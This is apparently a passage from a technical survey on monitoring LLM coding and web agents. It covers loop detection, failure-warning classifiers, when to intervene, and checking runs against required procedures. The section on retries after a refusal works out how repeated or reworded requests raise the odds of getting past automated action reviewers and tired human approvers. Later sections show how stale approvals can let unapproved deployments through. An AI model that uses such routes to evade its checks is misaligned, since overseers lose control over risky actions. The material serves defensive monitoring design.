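Like the Graphectory monitor, LivePlan replaces a blocked action with advice, and for the other signals it only adds advice. The advice is either a fixed message or a suggestion from a stronger language model, which LivePlan calls at most once every five steps. After five rejections in a row, LivePlan lets the next action through so that the run can't stall forever.

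The rules for repeated actions use the graph and don't compare results. For oscillation, the agent receives a fixed message that includes the words "the observation has likely not changed". In run A, the second test run would already count as an action revisit. The agent would only receive a piece of advice, but the same mistake in a blocking rule would stop a useful test.

#### The seven-step threshold

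The "prolonged" signals depend on a threshold of seven consecutive steps in one phase. The researchers set it using runs without a monitor, in which the longest such stretch averaged 5.64 steps in resolved runs and 7.61 in unresolved ones.

Because the averages are only two steps apart, the two groups can overlap a lot, and the results show that they do. LivePlan observed prolonged validation in 47.8% of MiniMax-M2.5's runs on SWE-bench Verified, but only 20.8% of runs failed. Even if every failed run included prolonged validation, more than half of the runs that included it must have succeeded. The threshold is therefore reasonable for offering advice but a poor reason to stop an agent.

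#### Results against the baselines

The researchers added LivePlan to SWE-agent and tested it with three models on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software issues. The table shows the share of issues resolved. SAGE, one of the alternatives, has a stronger model read a finished run and write a new plan, then restarts the agent.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
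|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| SAGE | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| LivePlan's rules with fixed messages only | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Stronger model advises every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised the three success rates from 38.2% to 49.4%, from 37.8% to 48.4% and from 74.2% to 79.2%.

The rules take a few milliseconds per task. With fixed messages alone, they raised success on SWE-bench Pro by 1.7 to 5.8 percentage points, a good return for so little computation. Most of LivePlan's larger gain depends on advice from a stronger model, which adds one to six cents per task.

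The rules mainly make the advice less likely to spoil runs that would otherwise succeed. Across the three models, advice every five steps turned 99 failures on SWE-bench Pro into successes but also turned 44 successes into failures. LivePlan turned 92 failures into successes and only 11 successes into failures.

Some of these changes are due to luck, because an agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on tasks where two unmonitored runs had the same outcome, and LivePlan's gains shrank to between 3.4 and 9.9 points. The gain was smallest for MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three models, which also oscillated least. LivePlan detected oscillation in 10.3% of its runs, compared with 95.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models may benefit less from these particular rules.

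#### A needed edit that the agent reverted

In one of the runs that failed only with LivePlan, MiniMax-M2.5 was working on an issue in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. At step 14, LivePlan detected prolonged navigation and consulted the stronger model, which correctly listed all five parts of the fix. The agent began to edit, but at step 56 it wrongly concluded that one of the necessary edits was a mistake, reverted it and then submitted an incomplete patch. In the run without LivePlan, the agent kept searching until step 24 and then solved the issue.

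The researchers blame the agent for failing to follow good advice. The alarm may also have come too early, since the unmonitored agent searched for longer and found everything it needed, but one pair of runs isn't enough to tell. None of the ten signals covers the reversal of a correct edit. To catch this, a monitor would need to link the undo to the edit it reversed and check whether anything stopped working.

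### Very light checks, and what to change on a retry

Dubey (2026) compared two kinds of lightweight monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. One is a statistical monitor that learns what healthy runs look like and raises an alarm when later steps become hard to predict. The other is a set of fixed checks. The main check recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received.

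The fixed checks caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 17% of correct runs.

Dubey had designed the checks by studying failures from this set, so a fairer test applied them unchanged to 120 new runs. The checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the check for required calls, and again raised no false alarms in the 64 correct runs. With so few correct runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The runs also came from small models on tasks with simulated tools, where a program can work out the right total, which is possible for few open-ended tasks.

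The statistical monitor was better suited to loops, catching between 48% and 100% of them across nine collections of runs. However, it has to be recalibrated for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it did little better than chance.

The repair experiment shows what makes a retry useful. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, returned each to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there.

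| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The detailed finding, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

A second attempt from the same point worked about one time in six. Naming the failed check nearly tripled that rate, the only improvement that remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. More detailed messages didn't help further, although nearly half of them contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, retrying with the failed check named raised success from 52% to 73% without breaking any correct run.

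In Dubey's small test of 25 runs with deliberate faults, rolling back and retrying worked in four out of five cases where the agent had drifted from its goal. It didn't fix runs where a tool was broken or the agent was caught in a loop, though looping runs did stop after 10 steps instead of 30. These results support identifying the type of fault before retrying, because a new attempt with a broken tool produces the same broken result.

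### Retries after a refusal

A refusal differs from a fault because the system is working as intended. Many deployed agents need approval for risky actions, and a second model often gives or withholds it. Such a check sometimes lets a bad request through. If it misses a share m of bad requests and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

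Real miss rates can be higher. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested the reviewer that OpenAI uses for its coding agent Codex. It missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far in pursuing its task.

| Attempts | 5% missed | 9.7% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% |
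| 20 | 64% | 87% |

Attempts are rarely independent, however. If a check always gives the same answer to the same request, ten attempts carry the same 5% risk as one. At the other extreme, the check never misses more than one of the ten attempts, and the risks add up to 50%. As long as each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the overall risk lies between 5% and 50%.

The chance can also change from one attempt to the next. An agent that rewrites its request after reading the reason for a refusal may be more likely to get it approved, even if it is only trying to comply. A reviewer that reads the earlier refusals may become stricter. The 40% is therefore a planning figure, and a developer should replace it with one measured on repeated requests.

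#### Limits in deployed coding agents

Stopping at the first refusal would be safest, but would also end many runs that could continue safely. Trębacz and colleagues found that after a refusal, Codex found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Both coding agents below therefore allow a few refusals before stopping. Their limits come from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation page, *permission modes*, and OpenAI's counterpart for Codex, *Auto-review*.

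| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals overall | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| At the limit | The user has to approve actions | The turn ends |

The overall limit is necessary because the count of consecutive refusals resets when an action passes. Twenty refusals would be far too many if they all concerned one dangerous request, since the risk in the table reaches 64%. But Anthropic notes that repeated refusals usually mean the check lacks information about the user's systems. A better policy would be to count refusals by intended effect, with a low limit for repeated attempts at the same effect and a higher one for the whole session. The limit should be one for irreversible actions.

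The agent's next action matters as much as the number. Codex's instructions require the agent to find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask, rather than seek the same result by another route. OpenAI also keeps timeouts separate from refusals, because a reviewer that didn't answer hasn't judged the action unsafe. A timeout is a temporary fault under the scheme above.

If Claude Code runs without any way to ask a person, reaching the threshold doesn't end the run. The refused action doesn't happen, but the agent continues and can make further requests, so unattended runs need a separate rule that stops them.

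Handing the decision to a person is also less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers had no sign that anything was unusual, so a request that reaches a person after three refusals should show those refusals and the reasons for them.

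## Warning of failure before a run ends

A rule can detect loops and repeated refusals, but many failing runs contain neither. An agent that has misread its task can work for twenty steps without an error message or a repeated action. Failure warning systems are meant to catch such cases by estimating the risk of failure after every step.

### Learning from the final outcome

Developers rarely know at which step a run went wrong, but they usually know whether it succeeded. They therefore cut each finished run into prefixes and give every prefix the outcome of the whole run. *Dream2Discern* (2026) states this rule for systems of several agents. If y is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, then

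label(t) = y for every step t

and a classifier learns to predict y from the prefix alone.

The first seven prefixes of runs A and B are identical but get opposite labels. The prefixes that end at steps 5 to 7 get the label "success" in run A, although only one test passes at that point. In run B, those that end at steps 1 to 4 get the label "failure", although both edits so far have helped.

A classifier can be trained on similar prefixes that have opposite labels. If n training prefixes look the same to the classifier and m of them come from failed runs, the usual training loss is smallest when it outputs m/n. For example, if seven of ten runs with an edit like the one at step 5 succeed, the classifier should learn to output a risk of 30%. Like the promise score in AgentPRM, this risk estimate forecasts the outcome and doesn't measure the current state of the program. The estimate becomes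 outdated when a new model repairs its mistakes more or less often than the old one.

A classifier trained on copied outcomes also learns to recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that when developers pool runs from many tasks, a predictor can get a high AUROC just by giving high risk scores to tasks that usually fail. Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and on 105 of them all eight runs ended the same way. For those tasks, a predictor can get the outcome right from the task alone, without using any of the agent's steps. A fairer test measures how well the risk scores separate failed from successful runs of the same task.

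Two other rules limit how many steps get the label "failure". One labels only the last few steps of a failed run. The other, from *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), starts labeling at the first critical error that the agent never corrected.

| Labelling rule | "Failure" labels in run A | "Failure" labels in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | None | Steps 1–7 |
| Failure within three more steps | None | Steps 4–7 |
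| First uncorrected critical error | None | Steps 5–7 |

The last rule fits run B best because it treats the work as sound until the wrong edit. But someone has to find that edit, and labels for decisive errors are often unreliable. The conflict at steps 5 to 7 remains under every rule because the two runs look the same there.

### Alarms that stay on and alarms that clear

A monitor raises an alarm when its risk score r(t) reaches a threshold γ. A persistent alarm then stays on for the rest of the run:

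alarm(t) = 1 if r(i) ≥ γ for any i ≤ t

A withdrawable alarm turns off when the score falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds keeps small changes in the score from repeatedly turning the alarm on and off. The table shows both kinds of alarm on run A, with invented scores and thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4.

| Step in run A | Risk score | Persistent alarm | Withdrawable alarm |
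|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | Off | Off |
| 6 | 0.75 | On | On |
| 8 | 0.60 | On | On |
| 9 | 0.30 | On | Off |
| 11 | 0.05 | On | Off |

In run B, both alarms are on when the agent stops. At the end, only the withdrawable alarm distinguishes the repaired program from the broken one.

Persistent alarms also accumulate mistakes, by the same arithmetic as retries after a refusal. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step and independent steps, the share of sound 50-step runs that a monitor flags at least once is

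1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per step and its false alarms are independent, it will flag 63% of sound 100-step runs. To flag no more than 10% of sound 50-step runs, it would need a rate of about 0.2% per step. Real scores are not independent, because neighbouring prefixes share most of their content, so the true share of sound runs flagged is usually lower. Developers should therefore measure false alarms per run.

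Withdrawing an alarm helps only if the response can wait. If a monitor stops the agent at the first alarm, it makes no difference that the score would have fallen two steps later. Waiting until the alarm has lasted three steps avoids acting on brief false alarms but delays the response by two steps.

A monitor can also let a run continue when the outcome is uncertain. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a predictor that ends a run early only when it predicts success or failure with at least 90% confidence. On Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, it ended 45% of runs early and saved 20% of all steps. It predicted the wrong outcome for 16% of the runs it ended, so its stated confidence was too high.

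### PrefixGuard

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a failure warning from final outcomes alone. It works in four steps:

1. Convert each step of the run into a record with fixed fields, such as the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. A language model proposes the conversion once, before training, and plays no part afterwards.
2. Turn the record into weighted word counts, and from these sort the step into one of 16 or 32 event types. The types have no preset meaning, because training shapes them to help predict failure.
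3. Feed the event types into a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, so that the same event can signal a different risk after a different history.
4. Output the risk that the run will fail within H more steps. If H is infinite, this is the risk that the run will fail at all, and the training labels are the copied outcomes described above.

The alarm is persistent, but its threshold accounts for false alarms accumulating over a run. Huang and colleagues recorded the highest score at any step of each successful run in a separate calibration set. They set the threshold just above a level that about 90% of those runs never exceeded. This aims for a false-alarm rate of 10% per run, however long the runs are.

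The table shows results for the shortest and longest horizons. Lead is the average share of a failed run remaining when the alarm sounds, counting missed failures as zero.

| Tasks | Horizon | Sound runs flagged | Failures caught | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web) | 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| WebArena (web) | Infinite | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
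| τ²-Bench (customer service) | Infinite | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (mixed skills) | 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| SkillsBench (mixed skills) | Infinite | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | Infinite | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

PrefixGuard ranked risky prefixes better than every competing method at every horizon. The closest competitor was the kind of LSTM that Tax and colleagues used on business logs, and most of its alarms came just before the run ended.

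The long lead times at the infinite horizon are harder to interpret. Every task in the test set also occurs in the training set, so the monitor may have partly learned which tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues did not measure its performance on new tasks or new agents.

How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the agent fails. About a third of the τ²-Bench test runs failed, and at the infinite horizon roughly four out of five alarms were correct. If only 5% of runs failed and the monitor still flagged the same share of failing runs and the same share of successful ones, 70% of the alarms would be false. A developer who switches to a more reliable agent can therefore expect more of the same monitor's alarms to be false.

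In one published example, PrefixGuard's risk scores distinguished a recovery from a string of failed repairs. Two customer-service agents had to get picture messages working on a phone, and both began with the same diagnosis and a top-up of mobile data. One then fixed the problem by changing the phone's network mode, and its estimated risk stayed low throughout the recovery. The other repeated repairs without changing the mode. It entered a high-risk state at step 13 and again at step 19, one step before the run failed.

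### AgentForesight's false alarms

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to read each prefix of a run and output either "continue" or "alarm". Part of the training used pairs of prefixes that differ by one step. The correct output is "continue" for the shorter prefix, which stops just before the decisive error, and "alarm" for the longer one, which includes it. The test ends at the first alarm, so the model cannot retract it.

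AgentForesight flagged 4 of 169 safe runs, or 2.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, flagged 43.2%, and GPT-4.1 flagged 85.8%. AgentForesight raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failed runs. Of these alarms, 50 came at the decisive error, 44 came one step later, 28 came later still, and 3 came too early.

Three of the four false alarms were on mathematics tasks, and all three had the same cause. In the published case, one agent solved a problem and a second agent, the verifier, checked the answer. The correct answer was 11, but a checking tool reported that 13 does not equal 11, and the verifier repeated this message. One step later the verifier reworked the algebra, got 11 and confirmed the answer, but AgentForesight had already raised an alarm over the message. Its instructions are to ignore slips that an agent corrects within the same turn, but the verifier had not yet corrected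 this one. A system able to withdraw alarms could have cleared this one a step or two later.

The 2.4% false-alarm rate probably understates the problem, because Zhang and colleagues filtered the safe runs strictly. They removed any run with a tool error and used a language model to remove runs that strayed from their goals, partly because a later recovery can hide an earlier error. The test therefore contains few of the runs most likely to cause false alarms, yet self-correction still accounts for three of the four that occurred. Ordinary successful runs contain many more recoveries, so a developer should measure the rate again on unfiltered runs.

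Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the alarms help. They cut each of the 163 failed runs just before the step the monitor flagged, gave the agent the monitor's diagnosis and let it continue. With AgentForesight as the monitor, 107 runs then succeeded, compared with 98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72 for GPT-4.1. All of these runs had originally failed, so the test could not show how often an intervention makes an otherwise successful run fail. It also did not compare the interventions with simply trying again, which sometimes works.

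### When a failure becomes final

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied how much time a monitor has. They collected 1,794 command-line runs from 21 combinations of model and agent software, of which 1,184 failed. With help from a language model, two people independently marked three points in each failed run:

| Point | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determined the failure | 7 |
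| Lock-in | The point after which no correct recovery followed | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output that reveals the problem | About 16 |

In one run, the agent tried to move into a project's directory at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent began to build a website in the wrong place. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, but no error message appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work.

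The median gap between error and lock-in in the failed runs was one step, although the median error and median lock-in were five steps apart. Lock-in came immediately in 39% of the failed runs, while the gap was longer than ten steps in 239 runs.

#### Why "unrecoverable" is a finding in hindsight

Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable after lock-in, but they stress that they mean only that they never saw the agent recover, not that it couldn't have. Every failed run has a lock-in point by definition, and no successful run has one.

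In run B, the agent never repairs the wrong edit from step 5, so an annotator would place lock-in somewhere between steps 5 and 7. In run A, the agent is in the same state at step 7 but repairs the program one step later. The agent building the website could likewise have noticed the wrong directory at step 7 and moved its files.

Restarting the agent repeatedly from that state, as Shen and colleagues do, can show whether recovery is still possible. They define the "point of no return" as the first step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, with 95% confidence. Establishing that the chance is below 15% at a single step takes 16 restarts if all of them fail. The result applies only to that agent with that many steps left. A better model, or a hint from a person, might still rescue the run.

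#### Can a monitor tell in time?

Zhao and colleagues took 2,659 prefixes from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether each run had already passed lock-in. Its "yes" answers were right 82% of the time. But it identified only 18.2% of the locked-in prefixes when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and the median warning time was zero.

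The requirements helped most when the agent's behaviour looked normal. For failures where the agent ignored a requirement, recall rose from 3% to 22%. For failures caused by the environment, such as a blocked connection, recall rose only from 38% to 42%, because these failures are visible in the trace anyway. A monitor should therefore always receive the full task description.

The monitor may not have been wrong about some of the prefixes it missed. If an agent could still have recovered from that state, "not yet lost" was a reasonable answer, even though this agent failed. The low recall therefore reflects both a weak monitor and labels that depend on what happened later.

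### How often agents recover by themselves

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but the agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

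Duan and colleagues looked at individual errors. Their dataset, published in October 2026, covers 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. For each error, the annotators recorded when it began, when the agent recognised it, when the agent recovered, and what evidence in the trace would show that it had been repaired. Several failed attempts at one repair belong to the same error, but an error that returns after a confirmed repair counts as new. Two language models annotated the runs independently, and three researchers checked every annotation and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

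| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Repaired by the agent | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recovery | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The two columns come from different agents and different kinds of log, so they don't show that web errors are harder to repair. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. A monitor tuned to the older model would interrupt the newer one too often.

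Agents that repaired only some of their errors did no better than agents that repaired none. Among runs with at least one error, the agent completed the task in 60.0% of runs where it had repaired every error, 20.6% where it had repaired none and 18.0% where it had repaired only some. One unrepaired error can ruin the result, so a monitor should clear its alarm only when every known error has been repaired. These are correlations, and easier tasks may produce both more repairs and more successes. Even when the agent had repaired every known error, 40% of runs failed, perhaps because the annotators missed an error or the repair used up too many steps.

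Duan and colleagues also built a predictor, ReCoF, that reads up to five recent steps and estimates whether the agent will repair an error. On the desktop tasks, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent would not repair. When it predicted that an error would remain, it was right about 70% of the time, so roughly three in ten interventions would interrupt an agent that would have recovered. The researchers gave ReCoF the point where each error began, which a live monitor would have to find. They did not test any interventions.

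### When to wait and when to step in

Intervening on accurate predictions of failure can still make an agent less successful. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that require several searches, this lowered the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5%, even in its best setting. An agent based on GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% in its best setting.

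The outcome depends on what an intervention does to the agent. Let p be the chance that the agent will fail if left alone, r the chance that stepping in rescues a failing agent, and d the chance that it spoils a run that would have succeeded. Stepping in helps if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d, which means

p > d / (r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these numbers in a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks. The agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The estimate of d is rough because only about one run in ten succeeded without help. The failure rate was above the resulting threshold of 82%, so stepping in was expected to help slightly. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points.

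That rule compares stepping in now with never stepping in. A monitor can also wait a few steps and step in only if the error is still there. For a single error, let p be the chance that the agent never repairs it alone, and let r and d be the chances that stepping in rescues or spoils the repair. Let s be the chance that the agent repairs it during the wait, r′ the chance of a rescue after the wait, and C the cost of the wait as a share of the value of a repair. Waiting is better if

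s × d > p × (r − r′) + C

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids when intervening would have disrupted a repair already under way. The right side is the harm the delay causes.

Two of these numbers can come from Duan and colleagues' desktop figures. The agents never repaired about 45% of errors, and about half of the repairs took at most two steps, so for a two-step wait p is 0.45 and s is about 0.27. The other values are invented: d is 0.2, r falls from 0.40 to 0.35 during the wait, and C is 0.01. The left side is 0.054 and the right side is 0.033, so the monitor should wait.

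If the error is still there two steps later, the agent has about a 62% chance of never repairing it. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of repairing it in the next two steps, and the chance of a rescue would fall by another 0.05 in that time. The left side is now 0.020 and the right side 0.041, so the monitor should step in. The 62% chance is also well above the 36% needed to justify stepping in at all.

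How long a monitor should wait for an agent to recover depends on the task. Successful recoveries took a median of two steps on the desktop and five on the command line. Half of all recoveries take longer than the median, so passing it is a reason to reassess the run but doesn't prove that the agent is stuck. A monitor can reasonably wait longer if the agent has responded to the error than if the agent has ignored it.

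For tasks that leave no lasting effects, it may be best to let the run finish before intervening. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty predicts failure in long search tasks. Uncertainty was of little use as a predictor before the end of a run, partly because agents often abandon one line of search for another. Repeating finished runs in which the agent had low confidence worked better than intervening midway. Restarting during a run makes sense only if a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed in the remaining steps than the current one, and this becomes less likely as the steps run out.

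#### The exception for irreversible actions

Waiting assumes that a later intervention can still help. It can't if the agent's next action sends a payment, emails a customer or deletes the only copy of a file. The monitor should then hold the action until a check is complete, even if the estimated risk is low. Holding is worthwhile whenever

chance that the action is wrong × damage > cost of the check

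If a check costs $2 and a wrong payment would lose $5,000, the check is worth its cost whenever the risk of error is above 0.04%. In practice, this justifies checking every payment of this size. Holding a payment for a check also disrupts the agent's work less than a rollback or a change of plan, because the agent can continue with reversible work in the meantime.

The warnings described above come too late to stop irreversible actions. PrefixGuard updates its score after receiving an action and its result, and AgentForesight also judges steps that have already happened. If the action is a payment, the money has been sent by the time either raises an alarm. To stop an irreversible action, the monitor has to examine it before the system carries it out.

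## Checking a run against a required procedure

A monitor that checks actions in advance needs rules to judge them by. Many organisations already have such rules in their procedures, for example that an employee must verify a customer's identity before changing the account. Software can compare a whole run with a model of the procedure, or it can check separate rules about which steps must come before or after others. Either approach can give the wrong result when an agent backtracks.

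### Aligning run A with a procedure

Comparing a recorded run with a model of the required procedure is called conformance checking. According to Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, the leading method is alignment, a term that here has nothing to do with AI and human values. An alignment matches the recorded run with the most similar run that the procedure allows. It consists of three kinds of move:

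- A synchronous move pairs a recorded step with the same step in the procedure and costs nothing.
- A log move marks a recorded step as surplus and usually costs 1.
- A model move marks a required step as missing and usually costs 1.

The software looks for the alignment with the lowest total cost, then calculates

fitness = 1 − cost of the best alignment / cost of the worst alignment

*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes the worst alignment, in which no recorded step matches a step in the procedure. This alignment lists every recorded step as surplus, then every step of a complete run of the procedure as missing.

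Suppose the procedure is to locate the fault (L), patch (P) and validate (V), once each. Run A aligns with it like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | L | P | V | P | P | V | P | P | V | P | V |
| Procedure | L | P | V | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Eight of the eleven steps are surplus. The worst alignment has 11 surplus steps and 3 missing ones, so the fitness is 1 − 8/(11 + 3), or about 0.43.

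Run B stops after step 7 and has only four surplus steps. Its fitness is 1 − 4/(7 + 3), or 0.60. The strict procedure therefore ranks run B, which ends in a false report, above the run that ends in a complete repair, because run B's agent gave up sooner.

The alignment doesn't show which steps were mistakes either. Matching L, P and V with steps 1, 10 and 11 scores the same as matching them with steps 1, 2 and 3, and 15 alignments share that score. One of them matches the required patch with the wrong edit at step 5 and leaves the final repair at step 10 as surplus.

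Designers can give different moves different penalties. Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025), in *Federated Conformance Checking*, note that skipping a payment may be worse than sending too many letters. Lowering the penalty for a surplus step to 0.1 raises run A's fitness to 0.80, but it also raises run B's to 0.89, so the two runs are still ranked in the wrong order.

### Allowing repetition

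The obvious remedy is to allow repetition, so that the procedure requires L followed by one or more rounds, each consisting of one or more patches and then a validation. Run A fits this procedure with four rounds and has a fitness of 1. Run B lacks a validation after its last attempted edit, which adds a penalty of 1 out of a possible 10, so its fitness is 0.90. If the agent in Run B had run the tests once more, seen three of four fail and still reported success, the run's fitness would have been 1.

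As with replay fitness, an endless loop fits as long as each round ends with a test. The table also includes a run of 100 rounds, each with one patch and one test, in which the tests never all pass.

| Procedure | Run A | Run B | 100 failed rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, P, V once each | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| L, then any number of rounds | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| L, then at most six rounds, and all tests must pass on the version submitted | Conforms | Fails | Fails |

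The last procedure works better because it includes a limit and a condition on the state of the program. Limits are standard in conformance checking. Rehse and colleagues describe "cardinality rules", which set the minimum and maximum number of times an activity may occur. Checking the condition on the state requires the test results and a way to identify the version that the agent tested, as well as the order of activities.

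A check that requires only a partial order can still penalize surplus steps. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) turns written instructions into a graph of obligations, keeps only those that apply to the current request, and matches them with what the agent did. The agent may do unrelated steps in any order. But each obligation matches at most one observed step, and one of the scores is the share of observed steps that match. If every step of run A counts separately, that score is 3/11, or 0.27, even though the agent met all three obligations.

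Singh and colleagues tested ContractEval on 1,400 cases based on ten procedures. Each faulty case had one inserted fault, such as a skipped step, a wrong branch or an extra action. Language models that read the trace without a list of obligations detected 57.0% of the faults on average, while those that read only the final output detected 49.5%. With hand-checked graphs of both the obligations and the agent's behaviour, ContractEval found every fault. This shows that explicit obligations help, but the test included no faults that the agent later repaired.

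### Approvals that go out of date

Temporal logic expresses rules about order without describing the whole procedure. Its formulas combine events with a few operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G a | a holds at every step from now on |
| F a | a holds now or at some later step |
| a W b | a holds until b happens, or forever if b never happens |

With ¬ for "not", the rule "no deployment before approval" is

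¬deploy W approve

Suppose a reviewer approves the program after step 4 of run B, when three tests pass. The agent then makes the wrong edit at step 5 and deploys the program after step 7, when one test passes. The rule holds, because an approval came before the deployment. After the first approval, no change to the program can break the rule.

The corrected rule adds that every change starts the wait again:

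(¬deploy W approve) ∧ G(change → (¬deploy W approve))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". After each change, the agent must not deploy until it has a new approval. The deployment after step 7 now breaks the rule because the edit at step 5 came after the approval.

This version of the rule depends on which events are logged as changes. These should include undos, since an agent can undo an edit that the reviewer wanted, and changes by other people or programs. Even then, the rule can accept an approval meant for an earlier version. If the agent makes an edit while the reviewer is reading, the approval may arrive after the edit and appear to cover the new version.

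Tying each approval to a version fixes this:

for every version v: ¬deploy(v) W approve(v)

The state codes X and Y from run A can serve as versions. The undo at step 8 restores code X, so an approval given after step 4 covers the program again. Under the rule that counts changes, the agent would have to ask for approval again. The version rule saves the reviewer work, but it is suitable only if the approval concerns just the files, because effects outside them may survive the undo.

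Some rule languages make the outdated-approval mistake easy to make. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), the built-in rule Before(approve, deploy) compares only the first approval with the first deployment, so it accepts any number of later deployments after one approval. The language also has the operators G and W, but its built-in checks for tool calls search the whole trace, so a developer needs a custom check that takes the current step into account to write the corrected rule.

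### Breaches that last and duties that can wait

Whether a later action can mend a broken rule depends on the kind of rule. A safety rule forbids something, such as editing file C:

G ¬edit(C)

A response rule requires something to happen after a trigger. For example, every failing test run must eventually be followed by one in which all tests pass:

G(fail → F pass)

Bad prefixes, a concept from runtime verification (the study of checking systems while they run), explain the difference. A prefix is bad for a rule if the trace breaks the rule however it continues. The first five steps of run A are a bad prefix for the safety rule because they contain an edit to file C. The undo at step 8 adds an event to the end of the trace but doesn't remove the edit, so the rule remains broken.

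The response rule has no bad prefix. After any number of failing tests, the next test run might pass, so a monitor can't declare the rule broken until the run ends. Until then, it can give a provisional verdict that may change with the next step.

| Steps in run A | "Never edit file C" | "Every failing test run is followed by a full pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Holds so far | Holds so far |
| 3–4 | Holds so far | Duty pending |
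| 5–10 | Broken for good | Duty pending |
| 11 | Broken for good | Duty met |

The provisional verdict on Run B becomes a final breach only when the run ends with the duty still pending. An alarm for a broken safety rule should therefore persist, while an alarm for a pending duty should clear when the agent fulfills that duty.

A deadline removes this freedom. If a full pass must come within five steps of each failing test run, the failure at step 3 sets a deadline at step 8. Run A's full pass at step 11 misses it. AgentLTL has a deadline rule of this kind, but it counts steps only from the first occurrence of the trigger, so later failures set no new deadline.

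As with repaired errors, the record for run A should keep both the breach at step 5 and the undo at step 8. Deleting the breach would hide it from anyone investigating how often the agent edits forbidden files.

### AgentLTL: blocking calls that break the procedure

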